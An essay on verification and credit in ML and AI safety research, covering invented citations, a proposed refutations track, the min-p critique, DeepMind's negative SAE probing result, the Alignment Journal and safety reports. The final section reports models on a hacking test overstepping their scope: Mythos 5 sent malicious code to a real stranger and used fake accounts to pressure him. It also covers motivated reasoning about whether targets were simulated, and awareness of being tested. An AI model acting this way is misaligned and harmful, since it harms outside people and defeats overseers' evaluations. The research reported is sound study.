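Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used their company's detection software to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) traces them to 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned, each of which had been read by three to five reviewers. The true number may be higher. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, or about 260, has at least two references that are probably invented.

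Detection software makes mistakes too. The audit of AI survey papers now called *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) originally reported that 17% of citations could not be traced. The paper later withdrew that figure because its software had often misread references when extracting them from PDFs. Shmatko and colleagues had people check each flagged citation, so their lower count is probably more reliable.

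The NeurIPS board replied that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated", since authors might only have asked a language model to format a reference. A contributor to a statistics blog who signs as Jessica disagreed in the sarcastically titled *Machine learning research is not serious research*. She argued that references are part of a paper's evidence, so conferences should treat invented ones like invented experimental results. She did not much mind whether NeurIPS let the 2025 authors correct their papers, but thought the board should have made clear that it would not tolerate invented references in future.

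Both sides can use a story Jessica tells about a friend. Just before a deadline, the friend asked a language model to reformat a list of correct references. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors. The friend did not mean to deceive anyone, but did not check the result.

The board is right that a false reference does not prove that an experiment is wrong, but a penalty gives other authors a reason to check their references. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. At that price, NeurIPS could have checked all 5,290 accepted papers for about $210.

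Other conferences have been stricter. ACL, a leading language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, after software flagged their references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. A commenter on Jessica's post quoted an email from AISTATS, a smaller conference, which had lowered a paper's decision by one level if its designated reviewer broke a ban on machine-written reviews. Fifteen papers went from acceptance to rejection, but a paper chosen for special attention would only have lost that distinction.

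These penalties all came before the conference, while organisers still controlled the programme. Authors usually keep the credit after a conference, and a strong showing at NeurIPS can lead directly to job offers (Fortune, 2026).

### The proposed track

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better peer review can solve the problem. Reviewers are unpaid, often unqualified for the papers they are assigned, and have only a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Schaeffer and colleagues would rather let interested researchers examine a published paper for as long as they need and submit a critique to a later conference.

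The proposed track is called "Refutations and Critiques" rather than "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. For example, several well-known papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate as the internet filled with AI-generated text. Their experiments were sound, but they trained each new model only on the previous one's output, which assumes that developers would discard all human-written text. When other researchers kept the human text in the training data, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

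Conferences already accept some critiques in the main track, and have given awards to a few. Schaeffer and colleagues give three reasons for a separate track. First, many reviewers don't care about the paper being critiqued, and a few have links to its authors. Second, critiques need their own rules, because reviewers should check whether the original authors have had a chance to respond, and anonymity may be impossible if the evidence includes a public exchange. Third, a conference could link each critique to the original paper, so readers of one would find the other.

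Reviewers would apply four principles. A critique should be correct and rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check. It should be substantive, challenging a central claim, method or assumption rather than a minor detail or a missing credit. It should be constructive, with a professional tone and a focus on the research rather than the people. It should also be significant, judged by the original paper's influence and by how much the critique changes what the field believes.

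To prevent abuse, the original authors would be able to reply and would probably have a special role in the review, possibly over several rounds. The organisers would run a pilot first. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but has not created the refutations and critiques track.

### The worked example: min-p sampling

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) wrote *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* as a sample submission for the proposed track. It critiques *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025 and received an oral presentation. The critique later won an award at the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

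A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely words get chosen. High temperatures produce more varied text but can turn it into nonsense, so most samplers first discard the least likely words. The popular top-p method keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Min-p, the new method, keeps every word whose probability is at least

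p_base × p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest word and p_base is a fraction such as 0.1. If the likeliest words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%, top-p keeps three words. Min-p keeps only the first, because the cut-off is 8%. When no word stands out, min-p can keep many.

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than other samplers, citing human ratings, benchmark scores, comparisons by an AI judge, and evidence that programmers were adopting it. The critics re-examined all four kinds of evidence.

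Human participants rated text from three samplers, but the paper left out a third of the data, the scores for basic sampling, which discards no words. It also relied on one statistical test that pooled all the settings. The critics ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests because running more tests makes a false positive more likely.

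This refutes the claim that min-p was "consistently" better, but it does not show that min-p was no better. Its average score was higher than its rival's in all 12 comparisons, and if there were no real difference, about 0.6 of the 12 tests should have been significant, but five were. The tests overlap, which weakens this evidence, but a small advantage still fits the data at least as well as none. The critics therefore go too far when they say they have demonstrated that min-p did not outperform the others.

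The critics tested nine small models on school mathematics problems, each before and after its final training. For each sampler, they tried 31 temperatures and up to six other settings, using about 6,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor. They compared the samplers' best scores after equal numbers of attempts, to remove the advantage a method gets from extra tuning. The samplers were mostly indistinguishable. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the questions, so the critics reran the tests in the standard format. Min-p then did better on two models.

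For min-p, the original paper reported the higher of two win rates from an AI judge (52.01%, not 50.14%), but for top-p it reported the lower (50.07%, not 50.43%). The original experiments also covered about ten times as many settings for min-p as for basic sampling. Each win rate had a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the best of ten equally good settings would gain nearly three points by luck. Min-p's best setting won 56.5% of its comparisons, but when Nguyen and colleagues reran it with a different random seed, it won 52.9%.

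The paper claimed that more than 54,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used min-p, and that users had given these projects a total of 1.1 million "stars". The claim came from a search for the phrase "min-p", which returned many irrelevant results. The critics found that the leading language-model projects had only 453,000 stars in total. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the adoption figures.

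### The original authors' answer

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures, added the missing ratings to their table and, in the paper, thanked two of the critics. In the section on human ratings, they replaced "consistently scored higher" with a more modest statement, though their conclusion still describes min-p as consistently better.

The min-p researchers also ran a second human study. Their original software had applied temperature after discarding words, which they said weakened every method that discards words. In the new study, at a temperature of 3, min-p scored 5.80 out of 10 for quality in one setting, compared with 1.23 for top-p, whose text was incoherent. The critics replied that these gains appeared only at high temperatures, where all the scores were lower than at ordinary ones, so a writer who wanted good text would turn the temperature down.

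Nguyen and colleagues report a diversity score of 7.80 for min-p at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study and a good reason to use a high temperature. The critics calculated 5.80 from the published data, which is lower than every diversity score at the ordinary temperature of 1. The revised paper still gives 7.80. A journal editor could ask both sides to settle this from the data, but nobody at a conference has that job.

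In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) complains that Nguyen and colleagues made some of these changes after review ended and, as far as he could tell, without notifying the reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged some changes in a public comment, but their voluntary corrections still meant that ICLR published claims and data its reviewers had not assessed.

### Objections to the track

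The track could expose junior researchers to public attacks. Raff withheld the titles of papers he couldn't replicate for this reason. The min-p paper began as a hobby project and developed through a research fellowship, not in a powerful laboratory. Schaeffer replies that junior researchers are already harmed by errors in published work, because they get the blame when they can't reproduce famous results. He says that early in his career he failed to reproduce results published in *Nature* and at NeurIPS, and people accused him of incompetence. After he published his refutation, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed too. He was reluctant to name the people who had helped with the min-p critique, because questioning published work has serious downsides and little benefit.

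Formal review would probably protect both groups better than an argument on social media, where the researcher with more followers has an advantage. But it would not protect them equally, because researchers whose papers are criticised have to respond even when the timing is inconvenient.

The second objection is that the track would reward attacks over building things. Schaeffer and colleagues answer this by demanding that critiques be constructive and substantive. A more serious problem is that a track named after refutations gives researchers little reason to report that a paper was right. In the earlier example of 100 safety methods, 12.5 passed a first test, and 8 of those worked. If critics retested all 12.5 with an equally good test, about 5.9 would fail, including 1.6 that work. More than a quarter of the refutations would be wrong, and the track would have no place for the 6.6 confirmations.

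Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that refutations can be wrong, and cite one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. They want the track to have rigorous review and replies from the original authors. Calling the track one for "re-examinations" and accepting papers that confirm earlier results would also help.

Reviewers are also scarce. ICLR (2026) needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people this year, about four each. If critics submitted 300 papers and each needed four reviews, the load would grow by 1.6%. It would grow by just under 5% if a critique took three times as long to review because reviewers had to read the original paper and its authors' reply. This seems manageable. Review quality is the harder problem, because Schaeffer and colleagues blame flawed papers partly on unqualified reviewers, and their proposed track would need the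 same pool of people to judge the critiques.

A separate track might lower the standing of critical work. Main-track reviewers could start telling critics to submit elsewhere, and employers could treat the new track as second-tier. Schaeffer and colleagues point to the Datasets and Benchmarks Track as a model, and its example is encouraging. But a refutations track that was less selective, or left out of the main proceedings, might leave critics worse off.

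### What the 2026 tracks provide

Critics have more options now than when Schaeffer and colleagues made their proposal. The Evaluations and Datasets Track accepts audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, and the reproducibility challenge is now an official part of NeurIPS. The min-p critique shows that a refutation can earn a publication and a prize. That critique qualified for the challenge only because ICLR published the original paper in 2025, the earliest year allowed.

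Most of the gaps concern what happens to the original paper. Neither track appears to link critiques to the papers they criticize or give the original authors a formal right of reply, and *Turning Up the Heat* remains in ICLR's official proceedings. A critique of an older paper whose results are reproducible but whose interpretation misleads also has no obvious venue, unless the critique is surprising enough for the main track.

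### Where refutation already earns credit

Critics have long earned recognition in adversarial robustness, the study of whether people can fool a model with deliberately altered inputs. Researchers there regularly publish papers showing that other people's defences fail. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner won a best-paper award at ICML 2018 for a main-track paper arguing that many recent defences gave a false sense of security.

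One reason is that a defence usually comes with a claim precise enough to disprove, such as that a model will stay accurate as long as an attacker changes an image by no more than a set amount. Carlini later complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a privacy method, had never defined what they meant by "private", so nobody could disprove their claim.

A successful attack is also easier to believe than a failed replication. A replication may find that a training method does not reduce deception only because the researchers applied the method badly. An attack that gets past a defence is a working example that others can check, which suits reviewers who like to see something work. The 2018 paper also had a general lesson, because it found the same weakness in many defences, whereas a critique of one paper may interest only people who use that paper. It probably also helped that people in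 computer security expect others to attack their designs.

Safety researchers could adopt the first of these conditions without a new track. If the inventors of the training method tested in Paper A had claimed that it would cut deceptive answers by at least a third on a named test, Paper A could refute them. If they had only said that it made models "more honest", critics would have to argue about what that meant. Paper C, the evaluation report, would likewise have a better chance with reviewers if the company had stated how often its safeguards fail and the tests showed that they fail more often.

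## Research forums and the Alignment Journal

Even a journal that promised to publish Paper A before seeing its results would take months to publish it. Researchers who can't wait can post a result online the same day. In alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, many of them use LessWrong, a discussion site, or the Alignment Forum, a more selective site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. The founders of the Alignment Forum thought a website could do a job for which, two decades earlier, they might have started a journal.

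### Why researchers post on forums

Work appears quickly on forums, with no check for novelty, and the readers already know the subject. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a batch of short write-ups that included replications and negative results. The team thought the write-ups would interest other researchers but did not meet its bar for a paper.

Forums check work unevenly. In a comparison of venues, the founders of the Alignment Journal (2026), a new peer-reviewed publication, wrote that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Universities regard forum comments as informal, so experts get no academic credit for writing careful ones.

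Forum posts don't earn their authors formal credit either. They count for nothing under Nankai's points, the Hungarian weights or Technion's rule, however many people read them. This is unlikely to change soon. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research outside journals, expects that universities and funders may take years to count them. They would presumably take even longer to count a comment thread.

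Readers of Transformer, an online publication about AI, disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that safety research loses legitimacy without peer review because outsiders find it harder to trust. Another said that most junior researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, publish at main conferences, and that the rest work on things academics find uninteresting. If so, the work that stays outside conferences is work reviewers would not have wanted, and it may well include many replications and evaluation reports.

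### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, the DeepMind team posted its best-known negative result, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They began by saying that they did not consider the material a good fit for a paper.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, which mean little to a person reading them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to translate them. It turns the list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from f:

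f = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Here σ is a function that sets weak signals to zero, and training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of f at once. Researchers call these entries latents, and hoped that each would correspond to a concept that people recognise. If that worked, they could look for deception by checking which latents were active. But nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with, so it is hard to know how well an SAE works.

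Smith and colleagues therefore chose a practical task that anyone could score, detecting when a user is asking for help with something harmful. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safeguards. The obvious baseline was a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The SAE probe did the same with only a few latents. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought a probe built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn coincidences in the training data and would therefore cope better with unfamiliar requests.

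The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar ones, all based on two public datasets, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. A further 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking how many words a dangerous question contained. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

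The table shows the linear probe's AUROC and how much it fell when the team gave the probe the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Loss with the original SAE | Loss with an SAE trained further on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
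| Used in training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New but similar | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Different datasets and jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the plain linear probe put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. After the SAE processed the activations, the figure was about one in twenty, so the SAE lost information the task needed. Probes built directly from latents also did worse. A single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they did nearly as well as the linear probe on prompts similar to the training data. But they did worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

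SAEs did help in one way, by revealing spurious differences between the two training datasets. One of the latents that best separated the datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it, which probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly, or it may represent coincidences as clearly as the real signal. They guessed that several of these explanations were true but did not find out which. The Negative Results type that NeurIPS introduced a year later requires this kind of deeper analysis, which would have delayed their report.

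They announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They added that SAEs were not useless and that this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. Other teams had found similar failures when using SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge.

### The discussion under the post

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the experiment did not test what the DeepMind team thought it did. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He would have preferred a test in which people read the latents and chose which ones the classifier could use. A member of the team replied that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against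 SAEs, whether the fault lies with the SAE or with the idea that harmful intent is a single concept.

Marks and the DeepMind researchers moved closer to agreement. Marks agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of how a model works should change their minds. One of the DeepMind researchers now saw SAEs as a neat way to group data, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of such methods. A conference review would have allowed one written reply, and under double-blind rules Marks could not have signed his objection.

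Other comments show why forum review is a poor substitute. One reader criticised a technical proposal in the post, then admitted to having missed the section that addressed the criticism. Another recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes are excellent classifiers but often rely on coincidences. That result had appeared only as a figure in a longer paper, and the reader now thought it should have been a separate paper.

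LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to their curated list, partly because it reported negative results. Curation is the forum's nearest equivalent to a journal's certification, though thesis committees are unlikely to count it.

### The same finding as a conference paper

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which ICML accepted, reached a similar conclusion at the same time. Two of the DeepMind researchers were co-authors. The paper compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on 113 datasets, making it much broader than the forum post. It also showed that simpler methods could find the kind of dataset flaws that SAEs had seemed useful for finding. The team had first posted preliminary findings on a forum, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described the final results as substantially more negative.

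If turning a post like DeepMind's into a conference paper takes three more months, a researcher who spent that time on a new method instead could expect about 29 points, at the earlier rate of 9.6 a month. The paper would earn an average of 58 points over three submissions if reviewers treated it like any other, but only 27 if they accepted 10% of such papers each time. A doctoral student would probably take the risk and write the paper. Someone who already has a job at Google DeepMind needs the points less, and the team's readers already had the result.

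Researchers cited the forum post despite its informal status. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) treats it as a leading statement of the case against SAEs. The paper responds that the failures all involve looking for known concepts, and that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares SAEs with random baselines, also cites the post.

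The debate has continued in conference papers and preprints. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) accepts that linear probes beat SAEs on unfamiliar data, but argues that both fail when known concepts appear in new combinations, and recommends sparse coding, a slower method. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAEs could match a strong steering method once researchers chose better labels for the latents. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reported that a new design beat older SAEs on one popular benchmark, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets.

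Researchers still work on SAEs, but they now compare them with simple methods and ask what they are good for. DeepMind's post was only partly responsible for this change, because Kantamneni and colleagues and others published similar results in the same months.

### How the Alignment Journal works

The Alignment Journal is meant to combine a forum's speed with a journal's standing. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run it with philanthropic money. Eight senior editors decide what to publish, and a separate advisory board includes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year.

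The founders' most unusual idea is to pay reviewers. They have proposed a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and a bonus of $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, and the reviewer could earn $300 more by summarising the reviews for readers. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper, and compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper. A conference could hardly copy them, since at that rate NeurIPS would have spent about $65 million reviewing its main-track submissions in 2025.

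Reviewers are anonymous during review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. This lets them take credit for careful checking, though some may be more reluctant to recommend a colleague's weak paper or more anxious about approving one that turns out to be wrong. Payment will not motivate every reviewer, since employees of bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute cannot accept it.

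One reviewer also writes an abstract that appears beside the authors' own. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who should read it. The founders tried this in 2025 with papers from ODYSSEY, an alignment conference. One reviewer warned that readers of a decision theory paper might find its proofs "anticlimactic" because its contribution was conceptual. Another wrote that a paper on how abilities grow with model size did not explain its most surprising result. Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer's abstract, and they can ask for changes or withdraw the paper. The founders report very little conflict.

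This format would suit null results and replications well. Readers of Paper A mainly need to know whether it applied the training method properly, and a named expert who had spent days checking could tell them in a paragraph.

### What the journal will not review

The Alignment Journal's editors judge papers on correctness, insight and value. A paper is correct if its claims deserve belief, and the editors count it against a paper if others would struggle to reproduce it. A paper is insightful if it advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems, which does not require strict novelty. A paper has value if it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This is a much higher bar than TMLR's, and the editors direct work that might only be useful to someone eventually to preprint servers and journals that require only correctness.

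The Alignment Journal's editors say they would like more negative results, such as proofs that something is impossible, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can state. But they reject some kinds of paper without review, including benchmark and dataset papers, tests of model capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. They say a paper's main claim should matter even after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark".

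The Alignment Journal's founders chose this focus mainly because other venues serve such work worst. They think that machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in capability and that forums can't properly check difficult theoretical arguments. They also wanted to start with a narrow scope, because a journal can only judge subjects its editors know and even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new journal.

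Some readers wanted the journal to widen, or at least clarify, its scope. One suggested that "theoretical AI safety" would describe the founders' plans better than "alignment". Another asked about replications of experiments. A founder replied that the journal had no plans to accept them yet, and that in the founder's personal view they matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The founder was willing to change course if the editors disagreed.

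Rerunning code is easier than repeating a chemistry experiment, but that doesn't make replication less useful. More than a third of Raff's attempts to replicate papers failed, and in *SafetyRepro*, changing the settings alone reversed the safety rankings of models.

*The Alignment Journal* has been open to submissions from everyone since October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its website lists papers under review, including one on delegating the approval of AI agents' actions to other, possibly misaligned, agents. The journal does not appear to have published a paper yet, so it is too early to tell how strictly the editors will apply their rules.

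The editors would probably reject Paper C, the evaluation report, without review, because it applies existing tests to one model and would stop mattering once that model is no longer used. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading systems only if the studies add to people's understanding. Paper A could qualify as a refutation if it explained why the training method fails, for instance by showing that any method of that type teaches a model to avoid only the deception its trainers can detect. The editors would have asked for the same kind of explanation in DeepMind's post.

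In Paper B, the replication, the part that contradicts the original might count as a refutation, but the part that confirms it would not, so the journal would share the imbalance of the proposed refutations track. Authors also take a risk with a new journal, because it may not be on their university's list and they can't publish the same work elsewhere afterwards.

Posting on a forum carries no such risk, and all three could appear there first and be submitted to TMLR later. C gains the most because it could appear in the week the model comes out, while an official is still deciding.

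### Whether verification should earn as much as discovery

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes the opposite position from the Alignment Journal's founders. Most AI researchers need only one demonstration to show that a system can do something, but safety researchers have to show that it won't do something, even when people try to make it, and rare failures matter more than average performance. A safety claim that nobody has challenged could therefore be a single point of failure. Navaie concludes that independent verification should be rewarded at least as much as original discovery.

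The example of 100 safety methods gives a rough test of this. Suppose each working method that people adopt counts as one point and each useless one as minus one. The first 100 tests yield 8 working methods and 4.5 useless ones, for 3.5 points. Retesting those 12.5 successes leaves 6.4 working methods and about 0.2 useless ones, which adds about 2.7 points. That is about 0.21 points per test, six times the 0.035 from the first round. By this measure, replication looks like it gets far too little credit, even before counting the extra months it takes to invent a method.

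A third round would remove nearly all of the remaining 0.2 useless methods but wrongly discard 1.3 working ones, so it would lower the score unless a useless safeguard did at least six times as much harm as a working one did good. Navaie would say it often does, since the harm might be a catastrophe. That is plausible for a safeguard against AI-designed weapons, but much less so for a filter against rude replies. Navaie allows for this by requiring independent checks only for claims that a method reduces severe risks or justifies releasing a model.

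Navaie's evidence on the shortage is thin. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. With a sample that small, the 95% upper limit on the true share of papers citing such a check is 27.8% (z²/(n + z²), with n = 10 and z = 1.96). The share of claims that others have checked could be higher, because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and plans a larger study with a second coder.

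A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Navaie reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages come to about 0.6. All eight papers scored zero on reporting failures and null results, which fits the rest of the evidence better. Navaie acknowledges the limits of both studies and calls the code a proposal whose effect on research is untested.

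The Alignment Journal partly meets Navaie's standard. It pays and names the people who check papers, and it publishes their doubts, which few venues do. But $1,500 pays for a careful reading, not the four months of work that Paper B needs. A careful reading provides most of the verification a theorem needs, and computers can increasingly check the proof as well. The missing work matters more for the experiments that the journal accepts, because a reviewer who reads the code may still miss a setting that would reverse the result.

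Navaie proposes that venues require a replication package and a report from hostile testers before accepting major safety claims. An ambitious author would then have a reason to find a replicator, though the replicator would still need somewhere to publish. Navaie also proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If a paper costs what the journal's founders estimate, a funder that spends $10 million a year on safety could use this money to pay for 2 to 20 studies like Paper B.

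## Safety evaluation reports from AI companies and government institutes

Most reports like Paper C, which applies existing tests to a newly released model, now come from AI companies, government institutes and a few outside organisations that specialise in testing. Their staff still write conference papers, but their jobs don't depend on getting them accepted. These organisations publish safety reports for reasons other than academic credit, and those reasons affect what the reports include.

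### Why companies publish test results

Companies usually publish a system card with each major model, and some also publish longer documents arguing that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a misaligned model does serious harm in more than 60 pages, and bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

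Companies publish these reports partly because they promised to. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, count twelve leading companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies can rewrite their frameworks; Anthropic's August report, for example, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons.

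The law requires some safety evaluations and reports. California requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Publishing results on bias or flattery remains voluntary. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but not to publish the results.

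Companies also want customers and officials to think they are careful, which gives them more reason to publish a long report than to include findings that would make it less reassuring. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had disclosed that in 43% of its automated audits, the model's internal signals linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Officials would want that estimate because the model's good scores mean less if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

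### Institutes and outside evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it published separate reports on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, each of which resembles Paper C.

UK AISI also publishes null results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. The institute only had to decide that the government and the public should know this, whereas a university team would have had to persuade reviewers that the result was surprising.

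The institute focuses on national security and public safety, but has also studied flattery and whether chatbots admit to being AI. It depends on companies for early access to unreleased models, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company that disliked its reports could stop cooperating.

Outside evaluators face this problem more directly because their contracts can let a company block or redact their findings. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

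Their disclosure is helpful, but readers would never see a disclosure in a review that had been vetoed. Suppose evaluators write ten honest reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see eight reviews, seven of them favourable, so the favourable share would rise from 70% to 88%.

AI companies sometimes publish unfavourable findings about their own models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version.

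### The institute's study of its own incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents taking a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* described unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

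In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. The Record quotes the institute as saying that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident.

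Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, set out to test that explanation, in four steps:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that a model writes for itself during a long task, from just before the attack.
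2. They added between 0 and 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model carry on, with a simulator producing the responses it would have received from the internet.
4. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would hurt a real person.

The researchers ran this 25 times per model at each of nine levels of added information. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

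Most of the other models the researchers tested also sometimes attacked after saying that an attack would harm someone. The result depends on how the question is worded, though. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's public profile mentioned AI coding tools, though many real programmers use them. All the bad arguments they found supported continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

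The institute then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. In each one, the model is working on a hacking exercise with a clear target and has already failed several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the rate of severely harmful actions in a similar simulation that Anthropic built after incidents in its own testing.

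| Model | Runs by the institute | Tried to attack an outsider | Anthropic's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | about 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | – |

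Mythos 5 did worst in both simulations, so that finding is fairly solid. The two newer models' rates differ enormously between the simulations, perhaps because Anthropic's exercise had no legitimate solution while the institute's had a legitimate target. An official who saw only the institute's figures might think the problem was almost solved.

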